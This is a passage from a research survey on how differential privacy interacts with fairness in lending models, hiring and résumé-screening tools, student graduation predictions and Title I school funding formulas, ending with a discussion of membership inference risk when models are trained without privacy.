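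A private model that learned less from its data could move in the same direction. A group with a high default rate might then gain approvals overall while its safest borrowers lost them. In the audit, adding race and gender corrected the pricing errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so AUC alone is not enough to detect such errors.

### Who gains from more flexible models

Lenders have been moving from simple scoring formulas to machine learning, which can detect complicated combinations of factors. If these models help disadvantaged borrowers more than others, anything that weakens the models could hurt those borrowers more.

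Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found large gains in accuracy when they compared their model with a widely used credit score. The model combined a neural network with gradient-boosted trees and used 79 variables from Experian credit reports for a panel of one million US households. For people in the lowest fifth of incomes, the AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.855, while for everyone else it rose from 0.867 to 0.908. For people under 30, it rose from 0.824 to 0.881. The model was nearly as accurate for thin files as for thick ones, whereas the conventional score was much worse for thin files.

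Albanesi and Vamossy say that this contradicts Blattner and Nelson, but the two studies partly answer different questions. Blattner and Nelson tested whether treating the groups differently in training would close the gap. Their own results also show that machine learning outperformed a conventional score, by slightly more for minority applicants.

| People and model | AUC, minority | AUC, non-minority | Gap in points |
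|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applicants, VantageScore | 0.774 | 0.829 | 5.5 |
| Mortgage applicants, XGBoost | 0.840 | 0.887 | 4.7 |
| All consumers, conventional score | 0.802 | 0.864 | 6.2 |
| All consumers, machine learning | 0.881 | 0.910 | 2.9 |

The main disagreement is about how much of the gap machine learning removes. Albanesi and Vamossy, whose results are in the lower two rows, studied consumers in general and classified people as minority if they lived in a ZIP code where most residents are Black or Hispanic. Their data also include many people already behind on a loan. Predicting that such a person will stay behind is easier than predicting a first default, so machine learning may look better in their results than it would for typical mortgage applicants.

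Greater accuracy can leave some members of a group worse off, because they had benefited from the errors. In the study by Albanesi and Vamossy, people in minority areas who did not default rose about two percentiles in the ranking, while those who did default fell. But in a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was recorded, minority borrowers dropped by about one percentile relative to others, even if they did not default.

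Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, also found a mixed result in US mortgage data. Machine learning predicted default more accurately for every group, but Black and Hispanic borrowers benefited less than White and Asian borrowers. A more flexible model could produce this gap by inferring race from other variables, or by describing the relationship between finances and default more accurately. Fuster and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the second.

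The effect also depends on whether the lender is deciding approvals or interest rates. In an article for VoxEU, the same researchers write that machine learning would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages but would have unequal effects on interest rates. If private training undid some of the effects of machine learning, it might reduce approvals for these groups and narrow the differences in interest rates among approved borrowers.

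### Would private training take back the gains?

Flexible models may help people with thin credit files by learning rare patterns, such as what one missed payment means for someone with two accounts and a recent address change. DP-SGD limits the influence of unusual records, so it might remove part of that gain. None of these lending studies tested this hypothesis by training a private model, and their results give reasons both to take it seriously and to doubt it.

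One reason for doubt is that thin files are common. About 43% of minority applicants and 30% of others had one in Blattner and Nelson's data, as did 93% of people with low incomes in Albanesi and Vamossy's data. A private model trained on millions of records should be able to learn patterns that so many people share.

The gains may also come from simple changes. The amounts people owed accounted for 49% of the variation in Albanesi and Vamossy's rankings, compared with a published figure of 30% for conventional scores. The length of a person's credit history accounted for 8% instead of 15%, which helps new borrowers. A private model could probably learn these broad adjustments. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for rare combinations of details than for thin files in general.

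Researchers could settle the question by training a simple model and a flexible one on the same credit files, each with and without differential privacy, and comparing the results for thin and thick files within each demographic group. Suppose that without privacy the flexible model's AUC is 6 points higher than the simple model's for thin files and 3 points higher for thick ones. If privacy reduces these advantages to 3 and 2.5 points, it removes half the gain for thin files but only a sixth for thick ones. If it reduces both by 1 point, the loss is general and the hypothesis fails.

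The researchers would also have to check whether rare patterns were the cause. They could sort borrowers by how many others in the training data have similar files. If rare patterns are the cause, accuracy should fall mainly for borrowers with few close matches, and only a little for those with common kinds of thin file.

Tuning could distort the comparison. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, found that the settings used in training strongly affected whether a credit model treated women and men alike. Each of the four models would therefore need its own tuning, and the private models would need to be trained many times, with new random noise each time. The flexible model would have to be a neural network, or privately trained decision trees like those of Akkinepally and Sharma, because DP-SGD cannot train ordinary gradient-boosted trees.

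Finally, the test should include refused applicants, using their repayment of other debts as Blattner and Nelson did, because people with thin files are more likely to be missing from a lender's repayment records. It should measure calibration and wrongful refusals at a realistic cutoff as well as AUC. AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so a lender could use a private model that ranks thin-file borrowers almost as well as before and still charge them the wrong price.

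## Evidence from hiring tools and student predictions

Like the lending studies, the hiring and education studies below examined models trained without differential privacy, so it did not cause the gaps they found.

### Who gets selected and who would do well

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and half of each group would do the work well. A screening tool recommends 40 people from each group, so the selection rate gap is zero. But 35 of the 40 from group A would do well, compared with 25 of the 40 from group B. The tool passes over 15 good applicants in group A and 25 in group B, and its accuracy is 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

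An employer that hires all 80 will see more disappointing hires from group B. It may conclude that the group's applicants are weaker, when in fact the tool is less accurate for them.

Auditors can measure a selection rate gap from the tool's recommendations alone. They need performance records to measure how well the tool predicts performance, but these records exist only for people the employer hired and may reflect a supervisor's opinion. Audits of hiring tools therefore mostly measure selection rates.

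### Résumé screening by language models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models that turn documents into lists of numbers, so that a computer can calculate how closely a résumé matches a job description. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name associated with Black or White men or women at the top of each résumé, then selected the 10% of résumés that best matched each job. If names had no effect, every group would be equally represented among the selected résumés.

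The models significantly favoured White names in 23 of 27 tests, each of which paired one model with one occupation. They favoured men's names in 14 tests and women's names in three. Between White men's and Black men's names, they favoured White men's names in all 27 tests.

The published figure for White names, 85.1%, is the share of tests with a statistically significant preference for those names. It does not measure how much more likely White candidates were to be selected. The study included more than three million comparisons between résumés and jobs, so even a small difference could be statistically significant.

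The result also depends on how common the names are. In the main tests, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, in line with the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 14 tests and White names in six. The models may therefore have penalised rare names rather than Black names as such. Applicants with distinctively Black names would still be at a disadvantage if those names are rarer in practice. Privacy could increase that disadvantage, because gradient clipping limits what a model can learn from unusual examples, but the study did not test private models.

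More recent evidence mostly points the other way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 general-purpose language models act as hiring managers and decide whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, and only their names differed.

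The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The field experiment with 83,000 applications to large US firms found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. Two of the nine results would lose significance after a correction for the number of models tested.

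The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, did not clearly favour any race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to align newer models with human values may explain the reversal. But the study included only one model from 2023, which is not enough to establish how typical the earlier bias was.

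A small overall gap can also hide many decisions that depend on a name. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest preference for Black names, gave different answers for two equally qualified candidates in 15% of pairs. It chose the candidate with the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the one with the White name in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an overall gap of 3 percentage points.

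Other audits suggest that results also depend on the comparison used and the wording of job adverts. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. One model rated a poorly qualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while another rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name. A comparison between groups alone could miss such effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers and rate their interest in job adverts from 1 to 10. When the adverts used subtly exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black job-seekers, about 6.8 for both women and men. This test concerns who might apply, so it doesn't show whom an employer would select.

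Name-swapping audits cannot detect whether a tool undervalues the universities or career paths more common in one group, because the two résumés they compare differ only in the name. Barocas and Selbst describe this kind of error.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a specialised hiring model on both accuracy and bias. It reports that the language models classified résumés fairly well, but classifying a résumé correctly is not the same as predicting how well the applicant would do the job.

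### Do employment tests predict equally well?

Personnel psychologists have long compared test scores with later performance. They call the correlation between the two a test's validity. A correlation of 0 means the scores have no linear relationship with performance, and a correlation of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

*The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity* re-examines a 2011 meta-analysis by Berry and colleagues, which combined studies of cognitive ability tests in employment, college admissions and the military. The average correlation between test scores and performance was 0.33 for White and Asian test takers, 0.30 for Hispanic and 0.24 for Black test takers. Scores therefore accounted for about 11% of the variation in performance among White test takers and 6% among Black test takers.

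However, selection itself could produce this difference. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with performance in each of two groups. An employer hires everyone above a cutoff that is equal to group A's average score but one standard deviation above group B's. Among the people hired, the correlation falls to about 0.33 in group A and 0.25 in group B, even though the test predicts performance equally well for applicants from both groups. It falls further in group B because the scores of the people hired from that group span a narrower range.

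Psychologists call this range restriction. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014) found in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings* that a common cutoff reduced the spread of scores more among Black test takers than among White ones. Their simulations showed that such differences could explain the apparent gap in validity. The 2011 result is therefore weaker evidence of unequal prediction, though the simulations do not prove that the tests predict equally well.

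Biased performance ratings are another possible explanation. If supervisors rate some Black employees unfairly, a test that accurately predicts their work may still correlate poorly with their ratings. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* instead used objective measures of performance for 972 workers at a clothing manufacturer. Test scores correlated more strongly with performance for Black workers than for White ones, and a common cutoff would have underestimated Black applicants' performance. The study covers only one employer, but it shows that the direction of the gap can vary.

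The same problems would affect a comparison of private and non-private hiring tools. If an employer tested both tools only on people it had hired, it could not measure how privacy affected accuracy for rejected applicants. It might also mistake differences in range restriction for an effect of privacy.

### Predicting who will finish college

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey that followed US students from tenth grade, in 2002, until eight years after they were due to finish high school. The dataset has 15,244 records, though the main results leave out students with missing information. The researchers trained four common types of model to predict which students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree, using 27 characteristics such as grades, family background and type of school. They repeated this with 30 random splits of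 the data into training and test records.

The table gives the results for one type of model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The last column is a rough estimate of accuracy calculated from the other three.

| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 76% |
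| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 76% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 75% |

Gándara and colleagues' figures imply that overall accuracy is about the same for every group, and slightly lower for White students than for the others, although they conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The direction of the errors differs by group. The model wrongly predicted failure for a larger share of the Black and Hispanic students who graduated, and wrongly predicted success for a larger share of the White and Asian students who did not.

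The harm depends on how a college uses the predictions. If it used them for admissions, it would wrongly reject capable Black and Hispanic students more often. If it used them to offer tutoring, the same errors would direct extra help to Black and Hispanic students, while many struggling White and Asian students would miss out.

The results for Black and Hispanic students also varied more between the 30 divisions of the data. These groups had fewer records, so their results depended more on which students were in the training set. Private training would add another source of variation.

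Models trained on large datasets can still be less accurate for some groups. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) built two models from Virginia community college records. They trained one on 4.4 million course enrolments to predict whether a student would earn at least a C. They trained the other on 323,182 students to predict whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years. The AUC was 3% lower for Black students than for White students in the course model and 1.5% lower in the degree model.

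The course model also overestimated Black students' chances relative to those of White students. Among students with the lowest 30% of predicted scores, 47.2% of Black students and 53.8% of White students passed. If colleges offered help to the lowest 10%, they would reach 14.1% of Black students. The figure rose to 17.3% in a simulation that adjusted the selection until the chosen Black and White students had equal success rates.

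This and the finding that models underestimate Black students' chances can both be true, because one compares students with the same score and the other compares students with the same result. By the measures Gándara and colleagues used, the Virginia models also appeared to underestimate Black students. Black students had lower scores on average, so those who went on to pass were more likely than White students who passed to have fallen below the cutoff for a favourable prediction. But among students with the same low score, Black students were less likely to pass than White students.

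Bird and colleagues found no evidence that a shortage of Black students in the training data caused the bias, and training on a sample with a larger share of Black students did not remove it. The bias was more than twice as large among new students as among returning ones, who had longer academic records, and Black students tended to have shorter records. As with thin credit files, the missing information was about the person being assessed, so more records from other people would not replace it.

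Bird and colleagues write that nearly all studies of student success predictions have found some form of bias, and they refer readers to a 2021 review by Baker and Hawn. Most of the earlier studies that Gándara and colleagues describe found that models wrongly predicted failure more often for racial minorities, but results for other measures were more mixed.

### Did Wisconsin's warnings help students?

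Wisconsin used predictions of this kind in its public schools from 2012 to 2023. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 characteristics to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating on time, and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

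The system was reasonably good at ranking students, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones. But the scores were too low for most students, especially White students. In groups with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students received scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6.

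The scores were therefore closer to the truth for non-White students but could still disadvantage them. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would reach White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

To find out whether the labels improved graduation rates, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and below each cutoff. Students with almost identical scores should have similar prospects, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at a cutoff would probably be an effect of the label. The researchers estimated that labelling a student high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated increase from labelling a student moderate-risk instead of low-risk was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

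The labels may have helped, but the evidence cannot rule out that they made no difference. The comparison also measures only the effect of a different label on students near a cutoff, not the effect of having a warning system at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help schools gave.

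This uncertainty makes it hard to say how much harm privacy noise would do. If a high-risk label raises on-time graduation by 5 percentage points, about five fewer students would graduate on time for every 100 near the cutoff who lose the label because of the noise. If the labels have no effect, these errors would do almost no harm, but the state would also have little reason to collect the data and make the predictions.

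Perdomo and colleagues also tested a simpler model that used only information about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students this model ranked most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of those ranked most at risk by a model that also used information about individuals. They argue that help would be about as effective for either group, because both include many students who might not graduate. However, the simpler model would overlook struggling students in successful schools.

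School-level targeting would probably be easier to make private. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade and more than 500 high schools, or roughly 130 students per grade in an average school. At ε = 1, the noise added to a graduation rate for 130 students would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. The five schools Perdomo and colleagues single out had graduation rates near 70%, compared with a state average near 90%, so this noise would rarely hide the difference.

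A loss of accuracy may also matter less than the amount of help available. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) finds that increasing the number of people a programme can screen usually does more good than improving its predictions, except when the system explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. A state that adopted private training might therefore make up for a small loss of accuracy by offering help to more students, but it would still need to check that the same groups did not keep missing out.

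### How much data employers and schools have

The likely cost of private training depends heavily on the number of records, and these datasets differ enormously in size.

| Data | Approximate size | One record describes |
|---|---|---|
| A pymetrics model for one employer | At least 50 positive examples | A current employee |
| Clothing manufacturer | 972 | An employee |
| National survey of students | 15,244 | A student |
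| Wisconsin's training data for one grade | 300,000 | A student |
| Virginia's degree model | 323,182 | A student |
| Applications assessed by pymetrics | 4.2 million | An application |
| Virginia's course model | 4.4 million | A course enrolment |

A vendor may have millions of applicants but only a few dozen examples of success in a particular job, because an application becomes an example of good or bad performance only if an employer hires the person and shares the results. The vendor could combine examples from many employers, but good performance may mean different things in different jobs.

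The 4.4 million course enrolments also belong to far fewer students. As with a borrower who has several loans, protecting each enrolment separately would give the student much weaker protection. To protect students properly, the college would have to limit the combined influence of each student's enrolments, which would require more noise or less use of each student's data.

The limit proved by Mangold and colleagues shows roughly how much these sizes matter. Virginia's degree model is a logistic regression with 294 inputs. If everything else matched the census example, privacy at ε = 1 could change its equalized odds measure by at most about 6.5 percentage points. For a similar model with 27 inputs trained on the national survey, the limit would be more than 40 points. For the clothing manufacturer, it would exceed 100 points and so guarantee nothing. As before, the limit is loose and does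 not account for gradient clipping.

A dataset's total size can obscure how few people it includes from a particular group. If 5% of the manufacturer's 972 workers had a disability, it would have about 49 examples of how their test scores related to performance. The same share of Virginia's degree data would be about 16,000 students.

Small schools already struggle to make accurate predictions, even without differential privacy. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that small districts may have too little historical data to train a model and may need to borrow records from other districts. Liu and colleagues advise against differential privacy for small datasets and for tasks that need precise analysis. A small college might do better with a simple rule that needs no trained model, such as contacting every student who misses two weeks of classes.

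When an employer asks a finished language model to assess a résumé, differentially private training would not protect the applicant, because the model is not being trained on that résumé. Such training would matter if the employer or vendor trained the model further on past applications. The loss of accuracy would then depend largely on the number of those applications, rather than on the much larger amount of text in the original training data.

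### Measuring what privacy would add

None of these audits compared a private model with a non-private one, so they cannot show how privacy would change the gaps they found. Adding the accuracy losses from a benchmark experiment to these gaps would not give a reliable estimate, because privacy can change the direction of errors as well as their number.

Wisconsin and Virginia have the records for a direct test. Researchers could train the same type of model on the same students with and without differential privacy, then test both versions on a later cohort. If schools can help 11% of students, the most useful comparison would be how many eventual dropouts in each group fall outside that 11%. Researchers would have to repeat the private training many times, as in the proposed test on credit files. They would also need a cohort whose results the warnings had not already changed, or an estimate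 of that change.

An employer could run the same name-swapping audit on private and non-private versions of its screening tool to measure any change in who gets selected. To learn whether privacy made the tool worse at recognising good workers, the employer would also need to hire some applicants the tool rejected and measure their performance the same way as everyone else's.

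## School funding under privacy noise

Researchers have measured the effect of privacy noise on US school funding in dollars by running noisy counts of children through a federal grant formula. The noise goes into published statistics, not model training, so the results do not directly describe DP-SGD.

The results also come from simulations. The Census Bureau used differentially private noise in its 2020 census results, but the simulations model what would happen if it were added to counts that determine grants. *Impacts of Differential Privacy* (2023) examines a related case, planning for more racially and ethnically diverse elementary schools.

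### From a count of children to a grant

Title I, Part A of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act sends federal money to school districts with many children from low-income families. The programme has $18.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). For each district, the Department of Education multiplies the number of eligible children by a factor based on the state's spending per pupil, then adjusts the results to fit the money available. Most eligible children are 5- to 17-year-olds whom the Census Bureau estimates to be living in poverty.

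Four formulas divide the money, each with its own cutoffs. To get a Basic Grant, a district needs at least 10 eligible children, and they must make up more than 2% of its school-age population. A Concentration Grant requires more than 6,500 eligible children or a share above 15%. The National Center for Education Statistics also describes a "hold harmless" rule, which stops a district's allocation from falling by more than 15% in a year.

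The two main simulations of privacy noise leave out the cutoffs and the hold harmless rule. They use only the core of the Basic Grant formula:

District's share = (spending factor × eligible children) / (sum of the same product over all districts)

### Which districts gain and lose

Abowd and Schmutte's *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) used Title I to weigh the privacy of poor households against the total amount of misallocated money. In *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019), Pujol, McKenna and colleagues asked which districts would bear the errors. They did not have exact counts of eligible children, so they used the number of pupils eligible for free lunches in 15,650 districts. They added Laplace noise, which is symmetric around zero, and then set any negative count to zero.

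The table shows their results for Michigan, which had 888 districts, many of them small. Each change is measured from the correct grant to the average grant over many draws of the noise.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Standard deviation of the noise, in children | Smallest districts | Largest districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.01 times the correct grant | 0.001% too little |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 times | 0.05% too little |
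| 0.001 | 1,414 | 500 times | 50% too little |

The multiples for small districts look too high. The smallest Michigan district had 8 eligible pupils. Noise and rounding would raise its average count to about 10 at ε = 0.1 and to about 504 at ε = 0.001, which is 63 times the true count. A 500-fold increase would be plausible for a district with one eligible pupil. The direction of the effect is still correct. Large districts lost the most in dollars, and the largest loss at the strictest privacy budget was about $31,000 of every million dollars distributed.

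Florida had only 74 districts in the data, and the smallest had 49 eligible pupils. Its grants hardly changed at ε = 10 or 0.1, and its large districts lost less than Michigan's at ε = 0.001.

A more sophisticated privacy method made the outcome less fair than simple Laplace noise did. It grouped similar districts, added noise to each group's total and divided the result evenly within the group. This can reduce the overall error, but it moves the estimates for unusual districts towards the group average. At ε = 0.001, some Michigan districts received a tenth of their correct grant on average, whereas every district received at least 48% under Laplace noise. Pujol and colleagues found that 381 of the 888 districts were involved in at least one case where a district with more eligible pupils could expect less money than one with fewer.

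*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck, 2021) analysed the same formula with data on 16,441 districts. It also found that small districts tended to get too much and large ones too little. In New York State, some districts would receive up to $42,000 less than they should. Basic Grants average roughly $550 per poor child nationally, so $42,000 would pay for about 76 children.

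The $42,000 figure fits only the strictest privacy budget tested. The paper reports an average misallocation of $43,281 at ε = 0.001, $4,328 at 0.01 and $866 at 0.1. Even the lower figures may be too high. The paper's theory implies that a tenfold larger ε should reduce this kind of error about a hundredfold. Between the first two budgets, its measure of unfairness does fall that much, but the dollar amount falls only tenfold.

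A privacy budget of 0.001 is extreme. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 1,414 children, while the median district in a separate analysis of Title I had 1,465 school-age children of all incomes. Pujol and colleagues defend testing small budgets by arguing that an agency's total budget has to cover everything it publishes, so little may be left for any one set of counts. That argument makes 0.1 a reasonable budget to test, but it is weaker support for testing 0.001.

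### How noise that averages zero moves money

Even if the noise overstates a district's count as often as it understates it, the district's grants will be right in the long run only if the grant rises in a straight line with the count.

Because a district needs at least 10 eligible children to qualify, its funding doesn't rise in a straight line with its count. Suppose a district gets $550 per eligible child if its published count is at least 10 and nothing otherwise, and the agency adds Laplace noise to the count at ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 children and an average of zero in every district.

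| Eligible children | Correct grant | Chance of a wrong eligibility decision | Average grant with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $0 | 18% | $1,110 |
| 11 | $6,050 | 18% | $5,140 |
| 20 | $11,000 | 0.002% | $11,000 |

The district with 11 children gains $1,100 if its count is overstated by two, but loses its entire $6,050 if the count is understated by two. On average, it loses 15% of its money. The district with 9 children can only gain, and the one with 20 is too far from the cutoff for the noise to matter.

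Pujol and colleagues found the same effect in a rule that decides which places must offer election materials in a minority language. Maricopa County in Arizona and Knox County in Texas both qualified and received noise of the same size. In the simulation at ε = 0.1, Maricopa was always classified correctly, but Knox, which has fewer than 4,000 people and lies close to the cutoff, was classified correctly only 63% of the time.

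Setting negative counts to zero creates a similar bias. If 100 districts with 8 eligible children each and one district with 800 share $1 million, the large district should get half. At ε = 0.1, the noise often pushes a small district's count below zero, and setting those negative counts to zero raises the average small district's count from 8 to 10.2. The large district's count stays the same on average, but the total grows, so its share falls to about 44%. It loses about $60,000, and each small district gains about $600.

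A smoothly curved rule also produces bias. Fioretto and colleagues use the same kind of approximation as the analysis of DP-SGD, and in its simplest form it gives

Average error in the grant ≈ ½ × variance of the noise × curvature of the rule

Noise that averages zero causes no average error in a linear formula. The Title I formula is not linear, because each district's count is also part of the total it is divided by. If spending factors are equal, this slightly favours districts with more eligible children than average. The simulations show the opposite, so the rounding of negative counts must have had a stronger effect.

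The curve in the funding formula is fairly easy to remove. If the agency publishes the national total separately and uses it as a fixed divisor, each grant becomes a linear function of the district's own count. In tests without rounding, this greatly reduced the disparity and left the typical error about the same. It does not work for a yes-or-no cutoff, because a linear function cannot reproduce one.

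Pujol and colleagues tried adding money instead, so that districts would very probably get at least their correct grant. This took 8.2% more money at ε = 0.1 and 5.7 times the original budget at ε = 0.001.

### The same cutoff for a loan or a university place

A lender's cutoff works like the minimum count. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%, and privacy noise independently shifts each prediction up or down, typically by 5 points. An applicant whose prediction would be 52% without noise has a 34% chance of being refused, compared with 2% for an applicant at 60%. Although the noise averages zero for everyone, it will reduce approvals for a group whose members mostly score just above the cutoff and increase them for a group whose members mostly score just below it.

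At a university with a fixed number of places, applicants just above the line lose places to applicants just below it.

Combining conditions makes the errors less even. Fioretto and colleagues prove that when a rule has two requirements and the noise in each is independent, errors fall most heavily on people who meet both. Suppose a lender requires a minimum score and a minimum income, and noise creates an 18% chance of misjudging each one. An applicant who meets both requirements has a 33% chance of being refused, while one who meets neither has only a 3% chance of being approved.

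In lending, for example, noise that averages zero can still raise the average interest rate, because the break-even rate rises faster as the risk of default grows. If a lender loses the whole loan in a default, it breaks even on a borrower with a 20% risk by charging 25%. Suppose noise makes that risk look like 10% half the time and 30% the other half. The break-even rates are then 11% and 43%, which average 27%, so the borrower pays about 2 points too much. For a borrower whose true risk is 10%, the same noise adds only 1.4 points on average.

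The same reasoning applies to a private model, but the effect may differ in size because each district's count receives separate noise of a known size, unlike the predictions of a model trained with DP-SGD.

### Errors already in the counts

The poverty counts used to allocate Title I grants are estimates, and their errors misdirect grants even without privacy noise. Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, compared the effects of these errors with those of privacy noise. They simulated 1,000 sets of counts around the official estimates, using the Census Bureau's guidance on how wrong the estimates could be, and calculated the grants with and without privacy noise at ε = 0.1.

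Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, reran the original paper's code. Ordinary data error cost districts $1.058 billion in funding they were entitled to. Adding privacy noise raised this loss to $1.109 billion, or about 5% more. Steed and colleagues also found that the losses from data error fell particularly on marginalised groups, so errors in the grants are already unequal without privacy noise.

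Cui and colleagues objected that the simulation took the official estimates as the truth and added data error to them, although the estimates already contain error. Two alternative methods treat the true counts as unknown and pull extreme estimates towards a common baseline. One gave almost the same result as the original. The other put the loss from data error at $2.385 billion, with privacy adding 1.8%. In their published response (2023), Steed and colleagues called the proposal a valuable improvement. The estimated cost of privacy is similar under all three methods, between $44 million and $51 million.

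This result is consistent with the earlier simulations. At ε = 0.1, Pujol and colleagues also found tiny percentage losses for large districts, and their worst figures came from a privacy budget a hundred times stricter. The studies also measure different things. The earlier simulations measured average error, which is zero for a district that gets $10,000 too much one year and $10,000 too little the next. Steed and colleagues would count the second year's shortfall.

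A national total can still hide large effects on small districts. Suppose a district has 2,000 eligible children and an ordinary error of 10%, or 200 children. The squares of independent errors add, so privacy noise of 14 children raises the typical error only to 200.5. In a district with 20 eligible children and an ordinary error of 50%, the same noise raises it from 10 children to 17.

In *Child poverty by local school district*, Sojourner and Van Riper used a more realistic form of noise. They compared the standard 2010 census file with a differentially private version that the Census Bureau had produced as a test. Estimated Title I funding differed by 9% in the average district, and by more in small ones. About 0.4% of districts lost eligibility for Basic Grants and another 0.4% gained it. Among the fifth of districts with the smallest populations, 2% lost eligibility and 2% gained it.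 The standard file had its own, older privacy protection, so these differences don't measure error against the true counts.

Changes to the grant rules could reduce both kinds of error. In an interview for Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), Steed and Acquisti suggested averaging counts over several years. If the errors are independent from year to year, a four-year average halves their typical size, but grants would respond more slowly when poverty rises. Acquisti also warned against generalising too far from one programme.

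For now, the Census Bureau cannot add this noise to the counts. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, declared any use of "noise infusion" inconsistent with its policies. The bureau must therefore publish less detailed statistics or withhold some, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports. Less detailed statistics can also misdirect money. If the bureau rounded counts to the nearest ten, a district with 14 eligible children would appear to have 10 and would lose 29% of its grant. It would lose the same amount every year until its count changed, whereas random noise changes with each release.

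## Who is exposed when training is not private

Lenders, employers and schools would avoid the loss of accuracy if they trained their models without differential privacy, but this could let outsiders learn about people in the training data, and some groups face more of this risk than others. The evidence comes from researchers who attacked models they had trained themselves on public benchmark datasets. None of them attacked a credit, hiring or school system in use.

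### How researchers measure exposure

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records from their training data. In a typical test, half the records come from the training data and half do not, and researchers measure how often the attack classifies a record correctly. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Some papers instead report the advantage over guessing, which rises from 0 at 50% accuracy to 100 points at 100% accuracy.

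Average accuracy can make an attack look more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose that 10% of the people an attacker checks are in the training data. An attack that is right about 82% of members and 82% of non-members would flag about two non-members for every member. Another attack might flag only 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Its average accuracy across the two groups would be 52%, but 85% of the people it flagged would be members. Researchers therefore often report how many members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags very few non-members, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains. Different attacks also identify different people, according to *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), so one attack can miss people whom another would find.

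### What an attacker could learn

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm from revealing that a person's record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, or it can help confirm a sensitive detail in the record.

If a vendor trains a hiring model on job applicants, a person's presence in the training data could reveal to their current employer that they have been looking for another job. If a school trains a model on pupils in a behaviour programme, a pupil's presence in the data reveals that they were in the programme. But if the data covers every pupil in a state, a pupil's presence in it reveals nothing new.

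An attacker who knows most of a borrower's file might also try to infer the rest, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Jebreel and colleagues argue that the attacker can be certain only if the data covers the whole population and everyone with the same known details had the same outcome. Otherwise, the borrower can plausibly deny what the attacker inferred.

That deniability is probably weaker for unusual people. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that attacks tend to mistake people who closely resemble a member for members. Many borrowers might match a 35-year-old renter on an average income, but few would match a self-employed borrower with a foreign credit history, who would find it harder to claim that an attack had made this mistake.

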